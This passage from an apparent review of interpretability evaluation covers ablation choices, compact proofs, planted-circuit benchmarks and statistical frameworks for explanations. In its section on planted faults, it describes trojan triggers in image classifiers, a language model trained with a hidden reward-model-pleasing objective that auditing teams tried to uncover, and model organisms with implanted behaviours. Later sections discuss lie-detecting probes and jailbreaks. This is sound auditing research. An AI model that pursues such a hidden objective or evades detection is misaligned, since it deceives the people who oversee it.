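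Miller and colleagues found that the correct circuit depends on the type of ablation even in a tiny transformer compiled from a written algorithm, where the true circuit is known. One edge in this model carries only the position of each word, which is the same for every input. The edge counts as part of the circuit under ablation that sets it to zero, which destroys this information, but not under ablation that replaces its value with one from another input, which changes nothing. Three automatic search methods had appeared to miss part of the true circuit, but only because they replaced values while the reference circuit assumed zeros. All three recovered the circuit perfectly when the reference also assumed replacement.

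Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. Setting values to zero tests for everything the model needs to produce a name at all, while replacing them with averages tests only for what it needs to choose the right name.

### Criteria borrowed from science

A precise measurement is of little use if the claim behind it is vague. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* shows how to make a vague claim testable, using the example "Feature-selective neurons are the foundation of DNN function" (DNN means deep neural network). No experiment could refute this claim, because "foundation" could mean almost anything. The prediction that such neurons exist is testable, but confirming it would give little evidence about whether the network needs them. A better prediction is that silencing them will lower accuracy.

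A testable explanation is strongest when it is compared with a rival that predicts something different. If a network relies on single neurons that respond to curves, silencing one should lower accuracy on round objects in proportion to how strongly it prefers curves. If the network relies on directions spread over many neurons, silencing one of those directions should lower accuracy more than silencing a single neuron. In separate work, Leavitt and Morcos trained networks with a penalty on neurons that respond selectively to one class. The networks performed about as well without such neurons, and sometimes better.

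Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, require claims to be reproducible and predictive as well as falsifiable. They call a finding reproducible if it holds across repeated runs and on unfamiliar inputs. In their hypothetical example, a neuron causes a model to translate "the doctor" into Spanish as masculine. If every doctor in the data is a man, the neuron could represent "doctor" or "male", and it would be evidence of bias only if it represents "doctor". Testing the neuron on a sentence about a male nurse would distinguish the two possibilities.

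They call an explanation predictive if it identifies inputs on which the model will go wrong before anyone has seen it do so. Researchers can apply this criterion without knowing the true explanation, because they can check the prediction against the model's behaviour. But a correct prediction does not guarantee a correct explanation. In the earlier network with two copies of a bit, the explanations "A or B" and "A and B" predict the same output for every ordinary input.

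Philosophers of science have long asked how to choose between theories that fit the same data. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) applies their answers to mechanistic interpretability as a list of explanatory virtues, including accuracy, precision, simplicity and unification (accounting for many observations with one principle). These virtues could help researchers choose among the many equally accurate interpretations that Méloux and colleagues found for one tiny network, where simplicity alone was not enough to decide.

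### Compact proofs

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) measures the accuracy and simplicity of explanations numerically. It uses an explanation to prove that a model's accuracy over all inputs is at least some value b. A good explanation should permit a short proof and a high b. The proof consists of a general argument and a calculation on the model's weights, and its length is roughly the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation.

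They trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Average accuracy was 99.92 per cent. The explanation is that the model attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it. For the input 50, 40, 40, 40, the 50 gets over 200,000 times as much attention as each 40. For 50, 49, 49, 49, the 50 still gets just over half of the total. A proof can use this pattern to cover many inputs at once by checking only the hardest ones.

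| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try all 17 million inputs | 2⁴⁷ | 0.999 |
| Treat attention and copying separately, and check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 0.953 |
| Use more of the explanation | 2²¹ | 0.702 |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. Shortening the proof further lowers the guaranteed accuracy much more, and some of the other short proofs guarantee an accuracy of only about 0.000003.

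The guarantee drops because the proof, unlike ordinary ablation, must cover the worst case for whatever the explanation leaves out. Suppose 100 errors of 0.01 each add up. If their signs are random, the total is typically about 0.1, but a proof that can't rule out their all having the same sign must allow for a total of 1. Gross and colleagues identify this build-up of structureless error as the main obstacle. A weak guarantee therefore doesn't show that the explanation is bad, since the explanation may be nearly right and the leftover errors harmless in practice.

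This approach avoids the choice of ablation value that troubled Miller and colleagues, and *Evaluating Explanations* favours it because it rewards several virtues at once. However, it needs a formal definition of good performance, which is easy to write for finding the largest of four numbers, but nobody has one for a helpful chatbot answer. Gross and colleagues chose four numbers because trying every input, the baseline for comparison, was not feasible for longer lists.

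### When criteria conflict

A method that does well on one criterion often does badly on another. The table compares three attribution methods, using deletion results from Hooker and colleagues.

| Method | Scores add up to the change in output | Weight randomisation | Deletion without retraining | Deletion with retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | no | passes | appears to work | no better than random |
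| Guided backpropagation | no | fails | appears to work | no better than random |
| Integrated Gradients | yes | mixed | appears to work | no better than random |

*Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) notes that Integrated Gradients satisfies axioms such as completeness but, as measured by ROAR, is poor at finding the pixels that matter. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) notes that guided backpropagation and Guided GradCAM do very well on several other measures despite failing the randomisation test.

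VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared, the methods that do best under ROAR, fail the model recovery test of Han and colleagues. A linear model has the same gradient everywhere, so the variance of its gradients is zero, and VarGrad gives every feature a score of zero. For the same model, SmoothGrad-Squared returns the squares of the weights, which hides whether a feature raises or lowers the output. The plain gradient passes the model recovery test but does no better than random under ROAR.

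Some criteria would conflict even with better measurement. The entire network is a perfectly faithful and complete circuit, so making the circuit more compact risks making it less faithful or less complete. Correctness and coherence conflict whenever a model has learned something people would not expect. A faithful explanation of the pneumonia model would show that it predicts a lower risk of death for patients with asthma. Doctors rating explanations by how reasonable they look would probably give this one a lower score, even though it reveals the danger.

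## Tests with a known answer, with people and on practical tasks

Researchers could test whether doctors who see an explanation of the pneumonia model notice the danger to patients with asthma, instead of asking them whether the explanation looks reasonable. Doshi-Velez and Kim sort evaluations into three levels by how closely they resemble such a test. An application-grounded evaluation gives real users a real task, such as deciding whether a hospital should use the model. A human-grounded evaluation gives people a simplified task, such as predicting the model's output. A functionally grounded evaluation involves no people and measures a proxy, such as the length of an explanation. Proxies are the cheapest to use, but a good score on one matters only if it correlates with success on the real task.

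Most of the tests in the previous section are proxies. Researchers can make a proxy much stricter by building a model whose workings they already know.

### Networks with a planted circuit

Tracr, a tool from Lindner and colleagues (2023), compiles a program into a transformer's weights, so the correct circuit is known from the start. But Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench* that these networks look very different from trained ones. Most of their weights and activations are zero, and they have no features in superposition.

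Gupta and colleagues therefore trained new transformers to contain a chosen circuit. During training, they swapped activations between inputs and penalised the network when its output differed from what the chosen algorithm predicted. This penalty alone doesn't stop components outside the circuit from affecting the output. For example, if the output should be 3x + 2, the component assigned to the circuit might compute exactly that, while two others compute x and −x, which cancel. Swapping the assigned component always gives the right answer, but swapping just one of the other two can change the output. Gupta and colleagues added a second penalty, applied whenever swapping a component outside the circuit changed the output.

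The collection has 86 small transformers, of which 85 carry out compiled programs and one handles sentences like the one about Juana and Kristi. Even here, the known answer is slightly uncertain. Replacing the outputs of components outside the circuit with their averages had no effect, but setting them to zero sometimes did. Gupta and colleagues say this may mean that the planted circuits are not entirely accurate.

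They tested five search methods on 16 of the networks, scoring each by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a true edge above a false one. ACDC scored highest, but not significantly higher than edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which estimates each edge's effect from gradients at several points between two inputs. Plain edge attribution patching (EAP), which uses a single point, scored poorly. The gradients in these networks were very small, possibly because training continued until every swap in the validation data gave the right result. Such small gradients would disadvantage gradient methods, so the ranking may partly reflect how the researchers trained the networks.

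### From planted circuits to trained models

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, compared circuit-finding methods on one planted network and four ordinary language models. The tasks were sentences with two names, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions. For the ordinary models there is no known circuit, so the benchmark compares behaviour instead. Let m be the model's preference for the right answer over the answer to an altered prompt. The faithfulness of a circuit C is

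f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where N is the full model and ∅ is the model with every component overwritten. Each method supplies circuits of many sizes, from 0.1 per cent of the edges upwards. One score averages f over these sizes and rewards circuits that do the task well. The other averages the distance between f and 1 and rewards circuits that behave like the model. A method whose circuits had an f of 1.5 at nearly every size would do very well on the first score, but its distance of about 0.5 would be poor.

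The table shows results for sentences with two names. The planted network column gives AUROC, so higher is better. The other two columns give the distance from the model's behaviour, so lower is better.

| Method | Planted network | GPT-2 | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Patching every edge exactly | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| EAP, replacing activations with averages | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
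| EAP, replacing activations with values from another input | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| EAP-IG, varying the inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| EAP-IG, varying the activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

EAP-IG with varied inputs did best on average across all tasks and both scores. But on the planted network it did no better than information flow routes, a method that looks for similar vectors without intervening and was barely better than chance on Qwen. Exact patching was worse than random on the planted network but the best method on GPT-2. Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples because it is slow, which may partly explain these results. It also tests one edge at a time, which can mislead when edges work together.

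Gupta and colleagues describe their benchmark as a worst-case test because, they argue, a method that can't find the circuit in a small, simple network won't give faithful results in a large one. The GPT-2 result for exact patching doesn't necessarily contradict this, because the columns measure different things. A method could find edges that reproduce GPT-2's behaviour without finding the edges GPT-2 normally uses. A method's rank on the planted network poorly predicted its rank on the trained models.

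Mueller and colleagues also tested methods that look for an algorithm's variables in the activations, scoring them by interchange intervention accuracy. Distributed alignment search generally did best. When the variable was the position of the right answer to a multiple-choice question, it averaged 77 per cent across the layers of a Llama model, compared with 66 for selected neurons and 58 for selected sparse autoencoder features. Its advantage was that only it used the algorithm to construct its features, while the other methods used it just to select them.

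No method found good evidence of a variable for carrying the one in two-digit addition, and in a Gemma model the scores were at chance. The methods may have missed the variable, or the model may add in some other way. Researchers could tell which if they had planted the algorithm themselves, because they would know whether the variable was there.

A later competition used the benchmark, and Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*. Entrants improved circuits by combining the scores of several search methods and by discarding edges whose estimated effect changed sign between samples of the data. The best method depended on which score was used to evaluate the circuits. Results also varied between models. One entry, which traces whole paths through the network, had a distance of 0.02 on GPT-2 and 0.57 on Qwen for the same task.

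Another team improved on distributed alignment search by adding non-linear functions. On questions about which country a city is in, for example, average accuracy in the Llama model rose from 58 to 70 per cent. Arad and colleagues caution that such flexible functions may learn the variable themselves instead of finding it in the model. Sutter and colleagues proved that this can happen.

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, used planted circuits to test the faithfulness score. They took ten InterpBench networks, swapped some parts of each known circuit for others, and compared pairs of equal-sized circuits. They counted a circuit as better if it more often gave the full model's answer on new inputs when they replaced all activations outside it with activations from other inputs.

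On every task, when the faithfulness score used the same kind of replacement, it ranked the worse circuit higher in at most 9.3 per cent of the pairs that included the known circuit. The average loss in agreement was below half a percentage point. With zeros as replacements, the score ranked the worse circuit higher in up to 77 per cent of these pairs, and the average loss on one task was 61 percentage points.

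Geng and colleagues also compared circuits that four search methods had found in ordinary language models. The score ranked the worse circuit higher in 13 to 24 per cent of pairs, depending on the method, even when the replacement activations came from other inputs. This is weaker evidence of error, because another intervention test determined which circuit was worse. That test compares final answers while the score compares output probabilities, and two reasonable measures can disagree about which circuit is closer to the model.

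### Planted faults

Researchers can also plant a fault and see whether an explanation reveals it. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), by Adebayo and colleagues, does this with image classifiers trained to rely on an irrelevant cue. Feature attributions, concept-based explanations and lists of influential training examples were ineffective when the user didn't know which cue to look for, especially if the cue was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Attribution maps also sometimes pointed to a cue the model did not rely on, so a user who found a suspicious map would not know whether she had found a fault.

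In a benchmark that Casper and colleagues published in 2023, the fault was a trojan, a trigger that makes a network misclassify any image containing it. Most methods can't search for one. An attribution map, for example, explains an image that someone already has, which may not contain the trigger. Casper and colleagues therefore tested nine methods that generate new images designed to affect the network strongly. People looked at these images and tried to pick each of 12 triggers from a list of options. Several methods helped very little, and even with the better ones, people chose correctly less than half the time on average. They did best when they saw the output of all nine methods together.

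For language models, the planted fault can be a hidden objective. Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to do whatever it predicted a reward model would score highly. A reward model is the system developers use to grade outputs automatically during training. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three found it, using sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and prompts designed to expose unusual behaviour. The fourth team, which could only query the model, did not find it.

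This is one of the best results for sparse autoencoders on a practical task, but it doesn't isolate their contribution. The successful teams had access to the training data as well as the model's internals, so the comparison shows that greater access helped but not which kind of access made the difference. With one model and four teams, the result may also be partly due to luck.

A model organism is a model that researchers train to have an unusual behaviour. They usually make one by training a finished model further on a narrow set of examples. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) asked whether this makes the behaviour too easy for interpretability methods to find. Minder and colleagues had earlier found that the average difference between the activations of the original and altered models was often enough to reveal the planted behaviour. The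 method worked less well when the training data also included unrelated text.

Szablewski and colleagues planted three harmless behaviours in small language models: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, and mentioning submarines in military contexts. They used seven training methods to make 61 models. One method mixed the behaviour into a late stage of the model's original training, so the model never went through a separate round of narrow training. They trained another 96 models on transcripts from models that already showed one of the behaviours.

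A stronger behaviour is easier to find, so the researchers adjusted training until the versions showed it about equally often when a prompt called for it. They also checked what an investigator could learn without seeing inside the model. A language model that did not know the planted behaviour read answers to unrelated prompts and guessed what was unusual. It had almost no success with most of the models. The main comparison excluded the few models whose answers revealed the behaviour.

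The main comparison used four ways of reading the models' activations. In one, the researchers added the average activation difference to the model while it generated text and gave the results to the same kind of investigator. Another used an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about activations. The other two translated activation differences directly into words. The comparison excluded sparse autoencoders because they gave too little valid signal.

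Success in finding the behaviour depended strongly on how the researchers had trained the model. The behaviour was often harder to find when they had mixed it into the original training, and generally much harder to find in the models trained on transcripts. Apart from that, no training method consistently made detection easy or hard across behaviours, base models and interpretability methods. A high score on one model organism is therefore weak evidence that a method would find even the same behaviour in a model trained differently.

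The comparison with querying is also limited because the investigator saw only answers to unrelated prompts. Someone who happened to ask the Italian-food model for dinner suggestions might have noticed the preference quickly. The tools are most useful when nobody knows what to ask. To measure how useful they are, researchers would have to give a second investigator the same time and budget to question the model freely.

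### Whether people can predict the model

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested whether explanations help people predict what a model will do. In one test, participants studied examples with explanations, then predicted the model's output on new inputs without explanations, which could have given the answer away. In a second test, participants saw an input, the model's output and an explanation, then predicted the output for an altered version of the input.

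The researchers compared five kinds of explanation on text and tabular data and found clear evidence of a benefit in only two cases. LIME helped participants with tabular data, and explanations that compared an input with typical examples helped them with altered inputs. Participants also rated the explanations, but their ratings did not predict which ones helped.

A larger study by Colin and colleagues, *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested attribution methods for image classifiers on 1,150 people. The tasks were to identify a bias, to learn how a classifier solves a problem that untrained people find hard, and to understand a classifier's mistakes. How much a method helped varied widely between tasks, so its average benefit would be a poor guide to its benefit on any one of them.

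Prediction tests can also fail to measure what users need. A person may correctly predict a lending model's decisions for nearly every applicant and still overlook the rare group it treats badly. An explanation could reveal that group without noticeably improving predictions for other applicants. Doshi-Velez and Kim call prediction tests of this kind human-grounded evaluations, and someone still has to check whether a better score leads to better decisions in the real application.

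### Usefulness instead of guarantees

Because methods often pass one test and fail the next, some researchers would rather pursue useful results than general guarantees. Nanda and colleagues argued for this in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025). As Joshi and colleagues summarise it, researchers should choose proxy tasks where success would bring them closer to an ultimate goal, and measure progress by the model's behaviour on those tasks. Internal measures, such as how accurately a sparse autoencoder rebuilds activations, would no longer count as progress by themselves.

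Practical tests can reveal weaknesses that internal measures miss. Sparse autoencoders looked successful on several internal measures until researchers compared them with simple probes and prompts on practical tasks. A method can also be useful before anyone understands why it works. Joshi and colleagues cite work in which chess grandmasters improved after studying concepts extracted from a chess program, and other work in which adding a direction to a model's activations made it refuse requests.

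They object that success on a proxy matters only if it carries over to the real goal. Suppose researchers want to detect lies, but every lie in their test data comes from a prompt telling the model to play a dishonest character. A probe that detects role-play and a probe that detects lying would both get perfect scores, but only the second would detect a lie the model wasn't told to tell. Because the proxy can't distinguish the two probes, a perfect score on it doesn't justify using either as a lie detector.

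Joshi and colleagues see this as a problem of identifiability, because the evidence has to rule out explanations that would succeed on the proxy but fail at the goal. They cite edits to a model's knowledge that stop working when someone rephrases the question, and probes that fail on new kinds of data. They accept that success without guarantees may be enough for exploration, but argue that for safety-critical uses, developers also need to know why a method works and when it will stop working.

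How much a method must identify depends on the task. Joshi and colleagues think that recovering the features up to an invertible linear mixture is enough for sorting inputs into two classes, because a linear classifier can undo the mixing. Steering requires separating the group of directions that belongs to a concept from the others, and editing one piece of knowledge requires separating individual features. They therefore don't require a complete account of the model before a method can be used.

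It does demand assumptions that are hard to check in a large language model, as the earlier discussion of unique features showed. A pragmatist could answer that varying the proxy is easier than proving a theorem about it. The researchers in the example could add lies that involve no role-play, and the role-play probe would fail. Szablewski and colleagues did something similar by planting the same behaviour in several ways.

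This works best when the real goal can be tested. A company that wants to detect abusive messages can label a sample of those its model receives, run the probe on them and count the errors. It may need to repeat the check as the messages change, but it doesn't need a theory of features. For hidden objectives that nobody planted, there may be no confirmed examples to label. Researchers then have to rely on planted examples and on an argument that unplanted ones would look similar inside the model.

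## Proposals for a general theory

A general theory might supply the missing argument that results on planted examples carry over to unplanted ones. Several recent proposals aim at such a theory. The most useful theory would let researchers predict a method's failure before running it, but most proposals so far are better suited to naming failures that have already happened.

### Explanations as fitted models

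*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes treating interpretability as statistics. In its framework, an explanation is a simpler model that researchers fit to a network to answer certain questions about it. Researchers would then ask about an explanation what a statistician asks about a line fitted to data: what it estimates, how uncertain the estimate is, and whether another would fit equally well.

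Three choices define an interpretability task:

- a distribution μ over questions, such as "What would the network output if this activation were zero?"
- a class 𝓔 of allowed explanations, such as linear probes or circuits
- an error measure D, which compares an explanation's answer with the true one

Let C be the network together with the inputs of interest, q(C) the true answer to question q, and S_e(q) the answer that explanation e gives. The risk of e is its average error over the questions:

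L(e) = E_{q∼μ} [ D(q(C), S_e(q)) ]

The best explanation is the member of 𝓔 with the lowest risk. The task is identifiable if only one explanation has that risk, ignoring differences agreed not to matter.

Several familiar measures are special cases.

| Measure | Questions | Allowed explanations | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy | Which label goes with these activations? | linear classifiers | 1 for a wrong label, 0 for a right one |
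| Circuit faithfulness | What does the network output on these inputs? | subnetworks, run with everything else overwritten | difference between the two output distributions |
| Interchange intervention accuracy | What does the network output after this swap? | matchings between an algorithm and parts of the network | 1 if the outputs differ, 0 if they agree |

Probe accuracy and interchange intervention accuracy are each 1 minus the risk. For example, an algorithm that predicts three out of four swaps correctly has a risk of 1/4 and an accuracy of 3/4. Anyone who reports one of these measures has therefore chosen μ, 𝓔 and D, perhaps without noticing.

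The paper works through the network from the earlier section on interventions, in which A and B both copy the same input bit and the output is A OR B. If the only question is what the network outputs on ordinary inputs, A alone, B alone and both together all have zero risk. Preferring smaller circuits doesn't decide between A and B, because they are interchangeable. The paper then adds questions about the output after someone sets A or B to a fixed value. The table gives the error for each question and the average over all five, assuming the bit is 1 half the time.

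| Circuit | No change | A set to 0 | A set to 1 | B set to 0 | B set to 1 | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.7 |
| A | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.2 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For example, the circuit that contains only A fails when someone sets B to 1, because the real network then always outputs 1 while the circuit still outputs the bit. With the extra questions, only the circuit with both components has zero risk.

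More generally, if at least one allowed explanation answers every question perfectly, adding questions can eliminate perfect explanations but never create new ones. A researcher who can't decide between two circuits should therefore ask more questions about the network, but the rule doesn't specify which ones. In a network with two components, the interventions that will distinguish the circuits are easy to see. The paper acknowledges that finding such interventions in a large network is an open problem.

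### Four kinds of failure

The framework separates four problems that researchers often group together as fragility.

An explanation has estimation error if it would change with a different random seed or data sample. Estimation error also includes false positives from running many tests without correcting for their number. Standard statistical practice deals with most of these problems.

Misspecification means that even the best allowed explanation has high risk. In the earlier example, the best linear model of the product x₁x₂ was off by 1 at every corner of the square. Reducing that error would require a larger class of explanations, because more data would not improve the best linear model.

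Non-identifiability means that several incompatible explanations fit equally well. The paper describes this as the deepest of the four problems and traces it to two causes. In probes, attribution methods and sparse autoencoders, it arises mostly because too many explanations fit the same observations, so the main remedy is to restrict the class of explanations. In intervention methods, it arises mostly because the network contains several pathways that are each sufficient, so the main remedy is to ask more discriminating questions.

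The last kind of failure is a mismatch between the claim and the measurement, as when researchers measure how well a probe can read a concept and report that the network computes it.

This classification is useful because fixing one kind of failure can worsen another. Enlarging the class of explanations to fix misspecification can leave more explanations tied for the lowest risk. In an extreme case, Sutter and colleagues found that sufficiently flexible maps could match a network to any algorithm that met the paper's assumptions.

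However, the framework does little to predict whether an interpretability method will work. The risk resembles the expected error that a theory of interpretability would have to bound, but the framework only defines this error. To estimate it, researchers must obtain the network's true answers by experiment and compare them with an explanation they already have. The argument about interchangeable parts is an exception, because it shows in advance that no data on ordinary inputs can single out A or B, but researchers must already know that the parts are interchangeable.

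### Comparing a result with random networks

The paper's demonstration on BERT with random weights involves both estimation error and a mismatched claim. The researchers found the main directions along which each layer's activations varied across the 300 film-review sentences, then tested whether each direction correlated with the review's sentiment. Some correlations passed the usual 5 per cent threshold for significance, but about five in every hundred unrelated directions would do so by chance. The researchers deliberately did not correct for the number of tests, and they don't expect these correlations to survive a correction. The mismatched claim arises if someone credits the accuracy of the probe described earlier to BERT's training.

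To catch this mistake, the paper proposes running the same method on B networks with random weights. Let T be the score for the trained network, such as a probe's accuracy. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of random networks that score T or more) / (B + 1)

A test with 20 random networks can reach significance at the 5 per cent level, because its smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048.

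The researchers applied the test to three probing tasks, with 100 random networks for each. On sentiment, this time with 1,000 sentences, every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than the random networks. On parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better than the random networks. The third task used a small Pythia model to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The random versions kept the trained input embeddings, which already explained about 45 per cent of the variance in location. Passing the embeddings through random layers reduced this to about 38 per cent by the last layer. The trained model's final layers did significantly better than the random ones, which is evidence that training had added something.

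A layer can fail the test and still encode the property. The paper notes that the embeddings already contain much of the information about parts of speech, and that this information remains after passing through random layers. Training may also have taught BERT something about sentiment, even though the trained model's advantage was not significant. That advantage grew in later layers, and a larger sample might have made it significant. The paper also claims that no dead-salmon results can remain after comparison with fully random networks. This is too strong, because at a 5 per cent threshold a random network can still pass up to 5 per cent of the time.

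The random networks also have to suit the method. As one alternative that takes less compute, the paper suggests keeping the trained network but rotating a layer's activations at random. A standard linear probe can undo any rotation, so its accuracy would stay the same and p would be 1 whatever the network had learned.

### Three levels of claim

Joshi and colleagues focus on claims that go beyond their evidence. They use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causal questions, which rises from association to intervention to counterfactual. Evidence at one level does not justify a claim at a higher one. Their main example is a language model's refusal of harmful requests, which jailbreak prompts are designed to prevent.

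| Level | Question | Claim the answer supports | Claim it does not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do this layer's activations predict refusal? | Refusal can be read from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
| Intervention | Does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? | The change affects refusal under the tested conditions | This is the refusal mechanism, or the change will work on new jailbreaks |
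| Counterfactual | On this prompt, where a jailbreak succeeded, what change would have caused refusal? | This change would have worked here | It would work on other prompts |

Let y be whether the model refuses and h the activations at the layer. An association means that p(y | h) differs from p(y). An intervention compares p(y) with p(y | do(h := h′)), where "do" means that the researcher overwrites h with h′. An association can exist even when the intervention has no effect, as in the earlier network that stored whether a word was a noun but never used it.

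Counterfactuals are usually the hardest level because nobody can observe both outcomes for the same case. A doctor can't both treat and not treat the same patient. But a researcher can rerun a network on the same prompt with one activation changed and everything else held fixed, to find out what that change would have done. Joshi and colleagues also place claims of necessity and uniqueness at this level, and these remain hard to establish for networks because they require ruling out every alternative pathway.

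The ladder provides a limited forecast. Someone planning to train a probe can use it to know beforehand that the probe's accuracy won't justify a claim about controlling the model, though the claim may still be true. If two probes are equally accurate but steering works along only one of their directions, the ladder gives no way to tell which.

Joshi and colleagues want to go further by working out what the evidence can identify. They argue that this makes failures predictable, such as the poor performance of sparse autoencoder probes on changed data. However, Kantamneni and colleagues had already measured that failure, and nobody had calculated it in advance. The known limit of the sparse shift autoencoder is a better example, because a researcher can check before training whether two concepts always change together in the data. Joshi and colleagues list as an open question whether any criterion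 can predict which prompts an edit to a model's knowledge will carry over to.

### How often claims exceed the evidence

Joshi and colleagues also measured how well researchers' wording matches their evidence. With human oversight, the language model Claude Opus 4.5 extracted 186 claims from 50 papers on model internals. It assigned one level to each claim's method and one to its wording. "Predicts" counted as association, "mediates" as intervention, and "encodes" or "the circuit" as the highest level.

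One claim rested on conceptual analysis and received no score. The wording was stronger than the evidence in 99 of the other 185 claims (53.5 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 44 to 63). It was one level too strong in 76 claims and two levels too strong in 23. In a typical one-level gap, researchers patch some activations and report that they have found "the circuit". The rate was almost the same in abstracts (53.3 per cent) as elsewhere (52.9 per cent), so lack of space doesn't explain the overstatement.

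The figure depends heavily on how one reads a few common phrases. For example, "the circuit" may mean only the one the researchers found. In 12 of the 99 claims, the gap came entirely from conventional wording of this kind, and counting those claims as acceptable lowers the rate to 47.0 per cent. Hedges did not affect the score, so "may encode" counted the same as "encodes". The papers were not chosen by formal sampling.

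Seven language models, including Opus 4.5, repeated the classification from a fixed prompt. Their agreement on the level of the wording was 0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. This was below the threshold of 0.6 that the researchers had set in advance. The share of claims classified as too strong ranged from 34 to 66 per cent across models, and was 42 per cent for Opus 4.5 under these conditions.

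The paper is also inconsistent about "encodes". Its instructions for annotators put the word at the highest level, but its checklist for authors treats "X encodes Y" as a claim of association. If a researcher trains a probe and writes that the model encodes tense, the claim is therefore two levels too strong under the instructions but acceptable under the checklist. The study is good evidence that the field has no settled vocabulary, but much weaker evidence of the true rate of overstatement. Joshi and colleagues warn against citing the rate they report as a sign that the underlying findings are untrustworthy.

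### Symmetries between a model and its user

Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) start from the model and its user in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*. They argue that a definition of interpretability should let people test whether models meet it and design models that do. They propose four conditions, called symmetries because each requires something to stay the same when something else changes.

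- Inference equivariance: the user can predict the model. Translating an input into the user's terms and working out the answer by hand gives the same result as running the model and translating its output.
- Information invariance: the model reduces its input to a smaller summary that keeps everything relevant to the output.
- Concept-closure invariance: the model's concepts mean the same as the user's. Translating "black" as the French "noir" preserves the meaning, while translating it as "un" does not.
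- Structural invariance: the model has a form that the user can reason about.

The last three conditions make the first one practical to check. Checking directly that a user can predict how a classifier labels black-and-white images of 10 × 10 pixels would require trying all 2¹⁰⁰ possible images, or about 10³⁰. If the classifier first reduces each image to five yes-or-no concepts, there are only 32 cases to check.

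Whether a model is interpretable then depends on who uses it. Take a model that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A student who can only add up weighted inputs can't reproduce it, but a researcher who can also subtract 2 when both inputs are 1 can, so the model is interpretable to her but not to the student.

Barbiero and colleagues exclude some methods in advance. They reject standard feature attribution because it works on the raw input and leaves too many cases to check. They reject decision trees that operate on pixels because pixels aren't concepts. They also reject sparse autoencoders because the path from their features to the output has no structure that a user could reason about.

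These exclusions follow from the definition, but it is less clear that the excluded methods give wrong answers. A lending model with ten yes-or-no features has only 1,024 possible inputs, so the objection that there are too many cases doesn't apply. The gradient of a linear model gives its weights exactly. Sparse autoencoders helped one of the teams that uncovered a planted objective, even though the rest of that model was an unrestricted network. Barbiero and colleagues also only hypothesize that four conditions are enough, and they report no experiments.

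Joshi and colleagues object that the account does not specify how breaking a condition causes an existing method to fail. They also worry that conditions based on human concepts will lead researchers to overlook structure that affects a model's behaviour but has no human name.

*The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) states a similar condition in a more testable form. If a small change to the input representation leaves every shared concept unchanged, the output must not change. Rotating an apple does not make it less round, so a model that is supposed to use only roundness should give the same answer after the rotation. If the answer changes, the model is using something outside the shared vocabulary.

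A narrower use of symmetry yields guarantees about methods. If a classifier gives the same output when the whole image shifts left, the attribution map should shift left with the image. *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance* (2023) derives conditions under which popular methods are guaranteed to do this. One condition is that the baseline, if the method uses one, must not change under the shift. A completely black image meets this condition, but a black image with one white corner does not. Users can check this before running the method. However, the guarantee covers only how the map moves, so a useless method that gave every pixel the same score would also have it.

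### Explanations as summary statistics

Bordt and colleagues propose treating explanations as applied statistics. On this view, an explanation is a descriptive statistic of the model's function, much as an average is of a set of incomes. An average income can be correct and still hide the difference between rich and poor. People learn what averages leave out, and they could also learn what SHAP scores leave out.

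Some forecasts are possible because the formula for a statistic shows what kind of information it discards. A partial dependence plot for a lending model, for example, is an average, so opposite effects on different applicants may cancel out. Users still have to examine the particular model to find out whether they do.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts this view for questions about how a model's outputs relate to its inputs. But it objects that many claims about networks concern interventions, such as the claim that a component carries out one step of a computation. Researchers can't evaluate those claims without asking what happens when they change the component.

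### The conjecture that people can understand networks

The proposals so far assume that a network contains something a person could understand. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) state this assumption as a conjecture. They reason that a network that does well on new inputs must have learned regularities in its training data, and that regularities make short descriptions possible. For example, an equation and the starting conditions are enough to reproduce a long table of a pendulum's positions over an hour. By contrast, a network trained on random data may memorise its examples without learning anything general.

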